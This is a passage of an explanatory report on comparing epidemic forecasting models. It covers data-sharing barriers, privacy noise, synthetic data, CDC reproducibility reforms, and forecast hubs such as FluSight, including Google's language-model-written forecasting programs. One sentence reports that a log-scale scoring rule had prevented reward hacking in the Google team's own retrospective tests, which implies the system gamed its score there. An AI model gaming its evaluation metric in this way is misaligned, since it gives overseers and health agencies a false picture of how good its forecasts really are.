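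The individual forecasts are far easier to release. Forecasts for 52 states and territories on 30 dates, at four horizons and with 23 quantiles each, come to 143,520 numbers, which fit in a file of a few megabytes. If people made the forecasts, they are also the only part that can't be recreated. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* collected predictions from volunteers through a web application for 21 weeks, alongside forecasts from two models. Rerunning the code can reproduce the models' forecasts, but not what the volunteers expected in October 2020. The researchers published their code and a record of every forecast they submitted.

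Releasing everything takes time, which is scarcest when forecasts matter most. *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making*, the European survey of 66 pandemic studies, found that a frequent cause of late code was that teams had put quick results for the outbreak response ahead of documentation. That priority seems right for March 2020, but it is a weaker excuse in a retrospective comparison of neural networks, when no health department is waiting for the results.

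### Why teams withhold data

The same survey found that missing data were more often uncollected than confidential. Relevant data were missing for 40 of the 66 studies. In 27 cases nobody had collected them, in nine they took too long to get, and in seven privacy or ethical rules prevented access. These figures don't include data that a team had but wasn't allowed to share.

Patient privacy is the most familiar reason. Few people would object to a national weekly total, but a count of one hospitalized child in a small county may be enough for neighbours to identify the family. Agencies therefore often blank out small counts. Lyu and colleagues list this among the causes of zeros in epidemic data, and it can distort a comparison. Suppose an agency hides every count below 10 and a modeller's software reads the blanks as zeros:

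| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average error of the last-value baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real count | 12 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Published count | 12 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 7.7 |

The baseline's error is twice as large on the public file as on the real counts, so the baseline is much easier to beat there.

Researchers can sometimes publish data even when access to the original records is restricted. For *Dengue epidemiology and transmission intensity across Panama during 2000–2024*, the researchers needed approval from a university ethics committee and registration with the health ministry before they could use the anonymized records. They then published the data they had used, with their code.

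Companies hold other data and can stop supplying them. SafeGraph, an American company, sold data derived from mobile phones on visits to shops and other places, and many COVID-19 models used them to measure how much people were moving around. Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group that runs the Epidata archive, records no updates to its series from SafeGraph's weekly product after 5 May 2022. SafeGraph announced on its *Weekly Patterns* page that the product would no longer be available at the start of 2023. SafeGraph (2022) also wrote in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that it had removed data on family planning centres in response to public concern.

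Lyu and colleagues left mobility data out of their benchmark, and they cite the end of the SafeGraph updates as an example of why. A model that needs those updates can still run on 2021 data if someone kept a copy, but it can't forecast this winter, so its published advantage over a model that uses only case counts is of little use to a health department.

Some suppliers never allow publication of their data. The European modellers got mobility data mainly from mobile phone companies and other for-profit organizations, which sold the data or shared them under non-disclosure agreements. Some of these organizations also published coarse summaries.

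Governments control most of the remaining data. In *Epidemiological Data Challenges*, Fairchild and colleagues report that when one of them asked a health ministry for more detailed figures, the ministry sent a five-page request form that heavily restricted use and sharing. The data would take up to three months to arrive because local, state and territory health departments all had to approve the release. A three-month delay would be tolerable for a retrospective test, but a forecast of the next four weeks would be out of date long before the data arrived. Officials may have good reasons for caution during an outbreak, since early figures are often wrong and can affect travel and trade.

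The European survey also recommends more academic credit for sharing data and code. A team that spent two years collecting clinic records may get one paper out of them, while a rival with the same file could write the next paper in a month. Without that credit, many teams settle for a promise to share "on reasonable request", which Pokutnaya and colleagues describe in *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* as a way around journals' data rules. In medical meta-analysis, *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* reports that of 118 authors asked for data, only 22 supplied any, after 37 days on average, and 83 never answered.

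### Publishing only the forecasts

If a model uses confidential inputs to predict a public figure, its forecasts alone are enough to compare it with other models on the same weeks. One of the Swedish papers used mobile network data to predict COVID-19 admissions at two hospitals three weeks ahead. Its authors reported an average percentage error below 30% in 16 of 17 forecasts for one hospital and eight of nine for the other. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether that is good. A file with those 26 forecasts and the admissions that followed would let anyone compare their errors with those of a last-value baseline, without exposing any phone records.

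The file can't show how the team made the forecasts. The inputs may have contained later information, or the team may have tried 40 versions and published the most accurate one. A time stamp that the team can't alter, from before the outcome was known, rules out both. If the outcome is confidential, nobody outside the team can score the forecasts.

### Aggregated and synthetic data

Data holders can also publish totals for larger areas. Delphi's public archive includes aggregated counts from insurance claims that cover more than 35% of the US population, and three of the 11 datasets in SpatialEpiBench are series derived from claims. Outsiders can use these data to run any model that works with state totals, but they can't test a model that needs individual records, or find out whether a sudden drop means fewer patients or fewer insurers sending data. Users need a separate key and a data use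 agreement for the series Delphi keeps private.

Where even totals are sensitive, the holder can add random noise. For mobility data covering very small areas, as Delphi's *SafeGraph Mobility* page explains, SafeGraph used differential privacy, a method that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the published numbers. In its simplest form, for a count that one person can change by at most 1, the noise has an average size of

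$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the published count is off by 2 on average. That is 0.04% of a state total of 5,000 and 40% of a county's count of 5, so the noise could easily decide which of two models looks better in the county. Protecting a person who appears in several weeks takes more noise.

Synthetic data are artificial series. The simplest kind comes from a simulated epidemic and contains no patient records, and researchers can generate as many series as they need. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* argues that one epidemic is not enough to tell one forecasting method from another, so it simulates many outbreaks on artificial contact networks and then tests the methods on real mpox data from five cities. Simulated series can show that code runs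 and how a model behaves when the true course of the epidemic is known, but they can't show that it will forecast real admissions well. A simulator that uses the same equations as one of the competing models also unfairly favors that model.

Other synthetic series imitate a confidential dataset, usually through a generator fitted to the real records. Outsiders can use them to find bugs and practise with the right file format. But the generator would make forecasting easier than it is on the real data if it smoothed away holiday dips and reporting errors, and it would reveal private information about patients if it copied the records too closely. Researchers need to confirm any model rankings from such data on the real records.

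### A second test on public data

A team with private data can also run its model and competing models on a public dataset. Other researchers can then repeat that part of the study and add their own models. *EpiCastBench* offers 40 such datasets, but it scores only single-number forecasts, so it can't compare the ranges that hospitals need.

A result on public data doesn't confirm a result on confidential data. Suppose a model's error is 30% below the last-value baseline's on a hospital's own records but only 5% below it on public influenza data. The model may suit that hospital unusually well, or the private test may have been flawed, and the public result doesn't show which. Public data are also a poor test of a model whose accuracy depends on an input they lack, because only a reduced version of the model can be tested.

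### Sending the code to the data

A hospital that can't release its data can instead run other people's code on them. It publishes a sample file with invented numbers in the right format, and teams write programs that read it. The hospital then runs every program on the real records and returns the scores. Of all the substitutes for releasing the data, only this one compares several models on the confidential data themselves, and someone other than the developers runs the test.

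A hospital that can't release its data can run other teams' forecasting programs on them and return the scores, but this needs careful rules. The hospital should return errors averaged over many weeks, because a program that forecasts zero every week has a weekly error equal to the real count, so weekly errors would reveal the data. It should also limit the number of attempts. If a team submits 50 equally good versions, and chance moves their scores by about 2% (one standard deviation), the best will look about 4.5% better than the average. The hospital also needs staff, computers and protection against programs that try to copy the records. Outsiders still can't check the data for errors, so they have to trust the hospital to do it.

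I have seen no epidemic forecasting benchmark that works this way.

 

Lau, Metcalf and colleagues propose related arrangements in *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (2026), including secure environments where researchers can work on sensitive data. They also suggest federated learning, where each hospital trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. Federated learning helps with training, but comparing models still requires the hospitals to agree on a common test. It could also make comparison harder, because outsiders can't check whether a model trained on private records was trained on data from the weeks used in a public test.

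### Common data standards

Much of the work of comparing models on public data goes into making files match. In 2018, Fairchild and colleagues called for standards on how agencies publish, format and report epidemic data. They noted that the Philippine health department published many weekly reports as scanned images, and that Brazil's health ministry kept two lists of the same bulletins during the Zika epidemic, one months behind the other. A format called EpiJSON had existed since 2016, but only the R programming language had a library for it.

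Eight years later, Lau and colleagues describe similar obstacles, down to country codes that have two letters in one source and three in another. They want to build a single model, pretrained on many diseases, that needs little new data when an outbreak starts, and they argue that the field lacks the large, curated datasets that made such models possible for language and images. They call for:

- open datasets that cover many diseases, places and periods, with consistent place names and a record of where each figure came from
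- repositories that keep old versions and log every update
- shared tests in which conditions change, such as training on COVID-19 data from before the variants and testing on the Delta or Omicron wave

Lau and colleagues have developed a pretrained epidemic model, so they would benefit from such datasets, but so would anyone who wants to compare models. Standards can define what a date or a place code means, but they can't make two countries test the same share of patients. They also cost money to implement. Fairchild and colleagues acknowledge that a searchable website with automatic downloads is expensive to build and that many health departments are short of resources. A plain text file with a start date, an end date, a place code and a count in every row would provide most of the benefit at little cost.

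### What the CDC changed

Government modellers have faced the same criticism as academics. In *Infectious Disease Modeling* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten modelling efforts on Ebola, Zika and pandemic influenza. GAO reported that the CDC had not provided all the details needed to reproduce four of them, and that the agency's policies didn't address the reproducibility of models or code. It recommended that the CDC adopt guidelines for sharing "all permissible and appropriate information" needed to reproduce its results, including model code.

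The CDC agreed, and GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented. The main evidence is the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which the CDC launched in January 2023 and which publishes its code on GitHub. GAO also cites Open CDC, a platform for public datasets and code. Some other steps it lists, such as quicker internal review of publications, have more to do with speed than with reproducibility. The CDC has changed its practices, but GAO doesn't report having tried to reproduce a newer set of models, so the recommendation's status doesn't establish that outsiders can now rerun the CDC's work. A separate recommendation, that the health department monitor how its agencies coordinate their modelling, was still open in December 2025.

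The words "permissible and appropriate" also allow the CDC to withhold confidential data, which is necessary. The recommendation covers only the CDC's own research, so a university team whose forecasts the CDC uses can still keep its code private.

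## What do live forecast hubs settle, and what do they leave open?

A company that keeps its data and code private can still let outsiders judge its forecasts if it publishes them before anyone knows the outcome. Forecast hubs collect such forecasts every week. A hub can show which participating systems forecast best for one target in one season, but it gives much weaker evidence about why those systems did well.

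### A week in a hub

Kerr and colleagues use FluSight to show how a hub works, and the details below come mostly from its 2023–24 season.

1. Before the season, the organizers write a configuration file that defines the target, places, horizons and form of the forecasts. The main target was new influenza admissions each week in 53 places: the 50 states, Washington, DC, Puerto Rico and the whole country.
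2. Each team files a short description of its model, called metadata.
3. Every Wednesday, teams send one file per model. A row holds a single number, such as the 90% quantile for Ohio two weeks ahead. With 53 places, five horizons and 23 quantiles, a complete file has 6,095 rows.
4. Software compares the file with the configuration file and reports any errors. It mainly checks the format, so a forecast in which a bug had doubled every number would probably pass.
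5. The file goes into a public repository on GitHub, a site for storing code and data, which records when it arrived and any later change.
6. The organizers combine the forecasts into an ensemble. If three models put the 90% quantile for a state at 300, 340 and 900 admissions, the median is 340, so one wild forecast has little effect.
7. After the season, the organizers score the archived forecasts against the admissions that hospitals reported.

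Forecasts submitted a day apart can draw on different data. According to the 2025–26 rules of the FluSight Forecast Hub, the admissions figure for the previous week comes out on the Wednesday when forecasts are due, so a team that submits on Tuesday does not have it.

Hubs may also set conditions for joining the ensemble. The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub guaranteed consideration only to forecasts that arrived by 3 p.m. Eastern time on Monday. A hospitalization forecast had to include all 23 quantiles and every horizon the ensemble would cover.

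### From one challenge to shared software

In the early 2010s, many research groups had influenza models, but most published their results months or years after the season. They also used different targets and scores. Rebecca Borchering of CDC described this situation at a workshop summarized in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. CDC had responded to these problems with a public challenge for the 2013–14 season.

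In the first challenge, evaluators judged the 2013–14 forecasts qualitatively, and they introduced the logarithmic score a year later, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, a review of the early seasons. Similar challenges followed for dengue (2015), the *Aedes* mosquitoes that spread it (2019–20), and West Nile virus (from 2020).

Experience from FluSight helped researchers set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, when teams were publishing many forecasts in different formats. The hub stopped taking submissions on 1 May 2024, and CDC has since run a successor.

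Early hubs needed their own file formats and checking software. In 2022, academics and software developers who had run such hubs began the hubverse, a free set of file standards and tools. FluSight adopted it for 2023–24, and by late 2025 nearly two dozen hubs were using it. Researchers can now reuse much of a scoring script written for one of these hubs on the others.

### What a hub makes equal

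A hub meets many of the conditions for a fair comparison by design, without anyone having to rebuild a rival's model.

| Condition | What a hub does about it |
|---|---|
| Forecast target | Defines one quantity from one data source |
| Place and period | Offers every team the same places and weeks, though teams may skip some |
| Horizon | Numbers the weeks the same way for everyone |
| Information at the forecast date | Keeps out later data and corrections, because they don't exist yet |
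| Score | Lets organizers apply one score and one set of outcomes to all forecasts |
| Preparation of the data | Leaves it to each team |
| Tuning effort | Leaves it to each team, but nobody can tune a model on the outcome |
| Extra inputs | Usually leaves them to each team |

Compared with the papers in the earlier sections, hubs improve most in the row on information. Every team forecasting on 24 December has only the incomplete holiday figure, and the hub scores only the file each team submits.

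Teams in a hub have unequal resources. One team may add wastewater readings or buy mobile phone data, while another uses only past admissions. Teams can also enter several models, which gives them more chances to rank high by luck. The scores therefore reflect whole forecasting operations, including the people who run them.

### FluSight in 2025–26

CDC published its evaluation of the 2025–26 season on 30 September 2026. Thirty-four teams submitted forecasts from 53 models between late November and 20 May. CDC evaluated 39 of the models and excluded those that had submitted less than 75% of the required forecasts.

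The FluSight ensemble came seventh. It was one of 12 models that beat the last-value baseline in every jurisdiction, so about two thirds of the evaluated models failed to beat it in at least one. This result is a useful check on papers that report beating the baseline on a few series.

The season was moderate, peaking at more than 40,000 admissions in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble did poorly around that peak, and its 50% and 95% intervals both missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Those are the weeks when hospitals most need a forecast, but they make up a small part of a six-month average. A model could therefore rank high mainly by doing well in the long decline after January.

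The review of the early challenges found that short-term forecasts were also less accurate around the peak in the seasons before 2018, when the target was outpatient visits.

### Google's system in real time

Google's entry ranked first in forecasting flu hospitalizations, a result Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day CDC published its evaluation. The forecasts came from a revised version of ERA, a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs. Aygün and colleagues had tested the earlier version on past data as they stood on 1 May 2025. Those data included later corrections, which may explain much of ERA's lead over the COVID-19 hub's ensemble in that test.

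*Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* (Google Research, 2026) describes a new test in which the team submitted weekly influenza forecasts for every state, at every horizon up to four weeks, before the outcomes occurred.

| Disease | Google began submitting | Evidence of its standing |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | November 2025 | At or near the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026; first in CDC's evaluation in September |
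| COVID-19 | Late 2025 | At or near the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026 |
| RSV | Late 2025 | Strong in Google's own analysis in April 2026, when there was no public leaderboard |

In May, Dorfman and Brenner reported that Google's forecasts had the best season average for all three diseases. Their chart sets the score of each CDC ensemble to 1 and shows only the best of the other models. They also refer to public leaderboards for all three viruses, so an RSV leaderboard may have appeared after April.

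Martinson and colleagues are more cautious in their paper. They report that an ensemble of the AI-written models consistently "matched or outperformed" the hub ensembles, which allows for ties. They posted the paper on 15 May, five days before FluSight's last deadline, so CDC's evaluation of the full season is the better evidence for influenza.

Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards. He is also a consultant to the Google project, a co-author of its paper and one of the developers of the hubverse. This overlap matters less because the hubs keep the forecasts in public files, so anyone can recalculate the scores, and because CDC's evaluation put Google first for influenza.

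The real-time run rules out the advantages that the earlier retrospective test may have given the system. The programs had to use the same provisional admissions figures as everyone else's. Because the winter hadn't happened yet, Google couldn't choose programs by how well they forecast it, and the language model couldn't have read about it. The real-time run is therefore much stronger evidence than the retrospective test that the system can match or beat the best human teams.

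Martinson and colleagues call the RSV result a "cold start," meaning that the system had little past data to learn from, as it would in many new outbreaks. However, RSV is seasonal and forecasters can expect its winter wave, so success there is only weak evidence of how well the system would forecast a new virus.

First place doesn't show that neural networks forecast better than other kinds of model. Martinson and colleagues describe the AI-written models as methodologically diverse and say the system turns epidemiological theory into code, so the winning forecast may depend substantially on ordinary statistical and mechanistic models that a language model wrote.

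The influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards also calculate the weighted interval score on the logarithmic scale, which had prevented reward hacking in the team's own tests on past data. If the system optimized that score, it had an advantage over rivals that optimized a different one. Any team could have made the same choice, but a national agency that cares most about large states might rank the models differently.

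### A German hub where the ensemble did not lead

The German hub's results for 2024–25 were less dramatic. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports on eight models that forecast two main targets, visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital stays for severe ones.

German health agencies revise all these figures after publishing them, so the models had to begin with a nowcast, an estimate of what the latest incomplete figure will be once late reports arrive. The nowcasts were good overall, but some models' estimates were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. A retrospective test on final figures would not have required nowcasts.

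Most models beat simple benchmarks. When the researchers also counted the forecasts for separate age groups, most of the differences from a last-value baseline were statistically significant. But the data for all the age groups come from the same winter, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent groups would.

The models again forecast the peak poorly. Many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too soon. For severe infections, they predicted the downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February.

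The ensemble was among the best forecasts, but unlike ensembles in earlier related projects, it didn't consistently beat the individual models. The same has been true of FluSight's ensemble for several seasons. Mathis and colleagues found that it ranked second of 23 models in 2021–22 and fifth of 18 in 2022–23, and seventh of 39 is in line with those results. An ensemble is still a sensible choice for a health agency, because nobody knows in November which single model will beat it by May.

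One possible reason for the German result is that the models had the same errors. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but if most models predict the wave's turn too early, their ensemble will too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), an analysis of COVID-19 forecasting models, argues that a model's own accuracy is therefore only part of its value.

Suppose model A's errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of 10 and average out to zero. An agency can combine it with either model B or model C, taking the simple average. If the two models' errors have typical sizes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the typical error of the average is

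$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

| Model added to A | Its own typical error | Correlation with A's errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 7.8 |

Model C would rank below model B on a leaderboard, yet it improves the ensemble far more. A team that copies last year's winner may rank higher without helping the agency. Researchers can measure what each model adds to the ensemble because the hubs archive the individual forecasts, but the usual leaderboard doesn't include this measure.

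### Which part of the model helped?

Suppose a neural network that uses wastewater data ranks third in a hub and a statistical model that doesn't ranks tenth. The network may be the better model, the wastewater data may have helped, or the network's team may have corrected for late reports more carefully. The hub's scores aren't enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

Measuring the effect of one part of a model requires changing that part and keeping the rest the same. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* reports the real-time performance of a spline model, which fits a smooth curve to recent data, with and without one added component. The difference between the two versions is much easier to interpret than a difference between two teams' models.

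Martinson and colleagues also removed or changed parts of their system to see what each contributed, including an automated judge that checks whether a program still follows the scientific theory it should implement. Their evidence that the whole system works comes from the live season, but they tested the parts on past data, and tests of that kind are easier to get wrong.

Retrospective tests remain the practical way to study many variants, because no team could learn as much by entering them all in a live hub for one winter. *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles* (Felix, Rohani and Drake, 2026) tests 29 approaches to forecasting influenza admissions against a standard ARIMA model and the FluSight baseline. Forecasting the logarithm of admissions and then converting back helped most. The most useful extra input was average admissions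 across the contiguous United States, and combining models typically didn't help.

Teams could use hubs for smaller experiments of this kind by entering two versions of a model that differ in one respect. Several teams already enter more than one model. The 2026–27 list, for example, includes MIGHTE-Base and MIGHTE-Nsemble, and two versions of GLEAM_AI. If teams also stated exactly what differs between their versions, the hub would provide a real-time test of that difference with almost no extra work.

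### Do hubs require code?

The main hubs don't appear to require teams to share their model code. The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked new teams for at least one forecast file and a metadata file. Kerr and colleagues list the same two kinds of file as the modelers' responsibility in a hubverse hub. A team can therefore rank first for a season with a model that nobody else can run.

The metadata may not describe the model that made a particular forecast. *Model metadata*, a guide for hub organizers whose template comes from FluSight, recommends fields that are likely to stay the same all season and leaves changes to separate abstracts for each round. If a team replaces its neural network in January but keeps the model's name, the season's average score combines two different models, and a reader who misses the abstract won't know.

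Requiring code would probably drive some teams away, especially companies and groups with confidential inputs. A health agency that wants the best forecast next Wednesday has good reason to accept forecasts without code. Without the code, however, a health ministry in another country can't use the ranking to obtain a better model, and a researcher can't run the top-ranked model on last year's data.

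Kerr and colleagues want hubs to offer a few standard models in containers, which are packages that hold a program together with all the software it needs. The hub could then run those models on data that its organizers supply. They also propose "benchmark hubs," which would turn the archives of earlier hubs into test sets for machine-learning researchers. The hubverse archive of FluSight seasons from 2015 to 2020 already holds more than 29 million rows of forecasts from 99 models.

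Such test sets would also give developers scores sooner than live hubs do. CDC published its evaluation about ten months after the season's first forecasts. A developer with a new idea in January can't wait until autumn to find out whether it works, and a system that writes thousands of programs needs a score within minutes. Models developed on these test sets would still need to be tested in a live season, because developers can overfit an archive as easily as any other dataset.

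### How much does one season show?

In 2025–26, a model that never missed a deadline made about 5,400 forecasts, over roughly 26 weeks, 52 places and four horizons. These are weaker evidence than 5,400 independent forecasts would be, because influenza seasons in most states rise and fall within a few weeks of each other. A model that predicts too early a peak is therefore wrong in dozens of places at once.

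Suppose an evaluator wants to know the average difference in score between two models over $n$ places, and the differences have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two places. The $n$ places then carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 52 places and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.6. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2. These correlations are invented, but they show why thousands of forecasts can amount to a small experiment. Neighbouring weeks overlap in the same way.

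Several seasons give better evidence than one. If two models are equally good, the chance that a particular one of them wins five seasons in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But few models stay unchanged for five years, so a long record usually reflects a team's performance rather than that of a single model.

Rankings shift, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that model performance varied by season. Mathis and colleagues found that the share of models that beat the baseline rose from six of 23 in 2021–22 to 12 of 18 the next year.

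But the rankings aren't just noise. According to the review of the early challenges, the same team forecast best in every season from 2014–15 to 2017–18. With ten equally good teams, the chance of one team winning all four seasons would be 1 in 1,000. Those seasons shared a target, which may have made it easier to stay ahead.

Over ten seasons, teams that had taken part for longer also tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four of them. Teams may improve with practice, or weak teams may drop out. In either case, a newcomer's low rank is poor evidence against its algorithm. Google's first place in the season it joined is unusual given this pattern, though Reich and others on the project had worked on forecasting for years.

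Skipped weeks also make models harder to compare. A team can miss six of 26 weeks and still meet the 75% rule. If those weeks ran from mid-December to late January, its rank would depend only on the easier parts of the season. Pairwise comparison stops the team from gaining an unfairly low average error, but it can't show how the model would have done at the peak.

The final ranking leaves out teams that miss too many weeks. CDC names ten models that fed into the 2025–26 ensemble but missed the 75% mark, including those from the California Department of Public Health and CDC's own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics. The ranking doesn't show how these models did in the weeks they covered, although someone could work this out from the public files.

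### Diseases and places without a hub

The table shows how many models had contributed to some of the larger hubs by June 2025, based on the list by Kerr and colleagues.

| Hub | Organizer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| FluSight, since 2023 | CDC | 70 |
| RespiCast, syndromic indicators | European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control | 23 |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub, since 2024 | CDC | 19 |
| RespiCast, COVID-19 | European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control | 13 |
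| US RSV Forecast Hub | A group at Johns Hopkins University | 9 |

These hubs all deal with respiratory infections in rich countries. Hubs also exist for some viruses that mosquitoes and other insects carry, but most of the diseases in IDOBE have none. A paper on measles or cholera usually has to rely on retrospective tests, which have the problems described earlier.

A hub also needs enough teams. Kerr and colleagues cite research suggesting that an ensemble needs at least four different models to beat the baseline reliably. Poorer countries may not have the experts or the money to build that many models, although their burden of infectious disease may be ten times as high. The hubverse documentation and tools exist only in English so far, and setting up a hub takes technical skill. Even the German hub had only one model each for confirmed influenza and RSV cases, so each model could be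 compared only with its baseline.

Hubs also stop when their data are interrupted. US hospitals didn't have to report influenza admissions between late April and the end of October 2024, and CDC leaves those months out of its charts. The Flu MetroCast Hub, which collects forecasts for US cities, faced a similar gap in autumn 2025, when a government shutdown paused its main data source. The organizers planned to start with forecasts for New York City alone if the shutdown lasted until their first deadline.

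### The 2026–27 season

FluSight is running again, with 43 groups in the round of 2 December 2026, more than the 34 teams that took part in all of the previous season. The groups include Google, university laboratories, health agencies and a few individuals. At least four of the models that fell short of the 75% rule last season are back.

The data are a bigger problem than participation. In 33 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had filed complete reports for the latest week. Models that handle late reports well should have an advantage, but some figures may change considerably before CDC scores the forecasts.

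Since October 2025, FluSight has also accepted forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to influenza. CDC's September evaluation covers only hospital admissions, and the agency says an evaluation of the newer target will follow.

CDC is also funding a new influenza forecasting center at the University of Texas at Austin, one of six, under a five-year agreement (Yarbrough, 2026, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*). The team plans to try hybrid models that combine epidemic equations with AI. Five years would be long enough to enter these models in several FluSight seasons alongside a version without the AI part.

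In October, CDC launched a separate website with local forecasts of respiratory viruses. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports CDC's statement that the tool identifies state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches did. If so, the tool would help in the weeks when the FluSight ensemble has been weakest. The article doesn't name the previous approaches or describe the test. CDC could show how much the tool improves on them by posting its predicted peak dates in a public repository each week, next to those implied by the FluSight forecasts.
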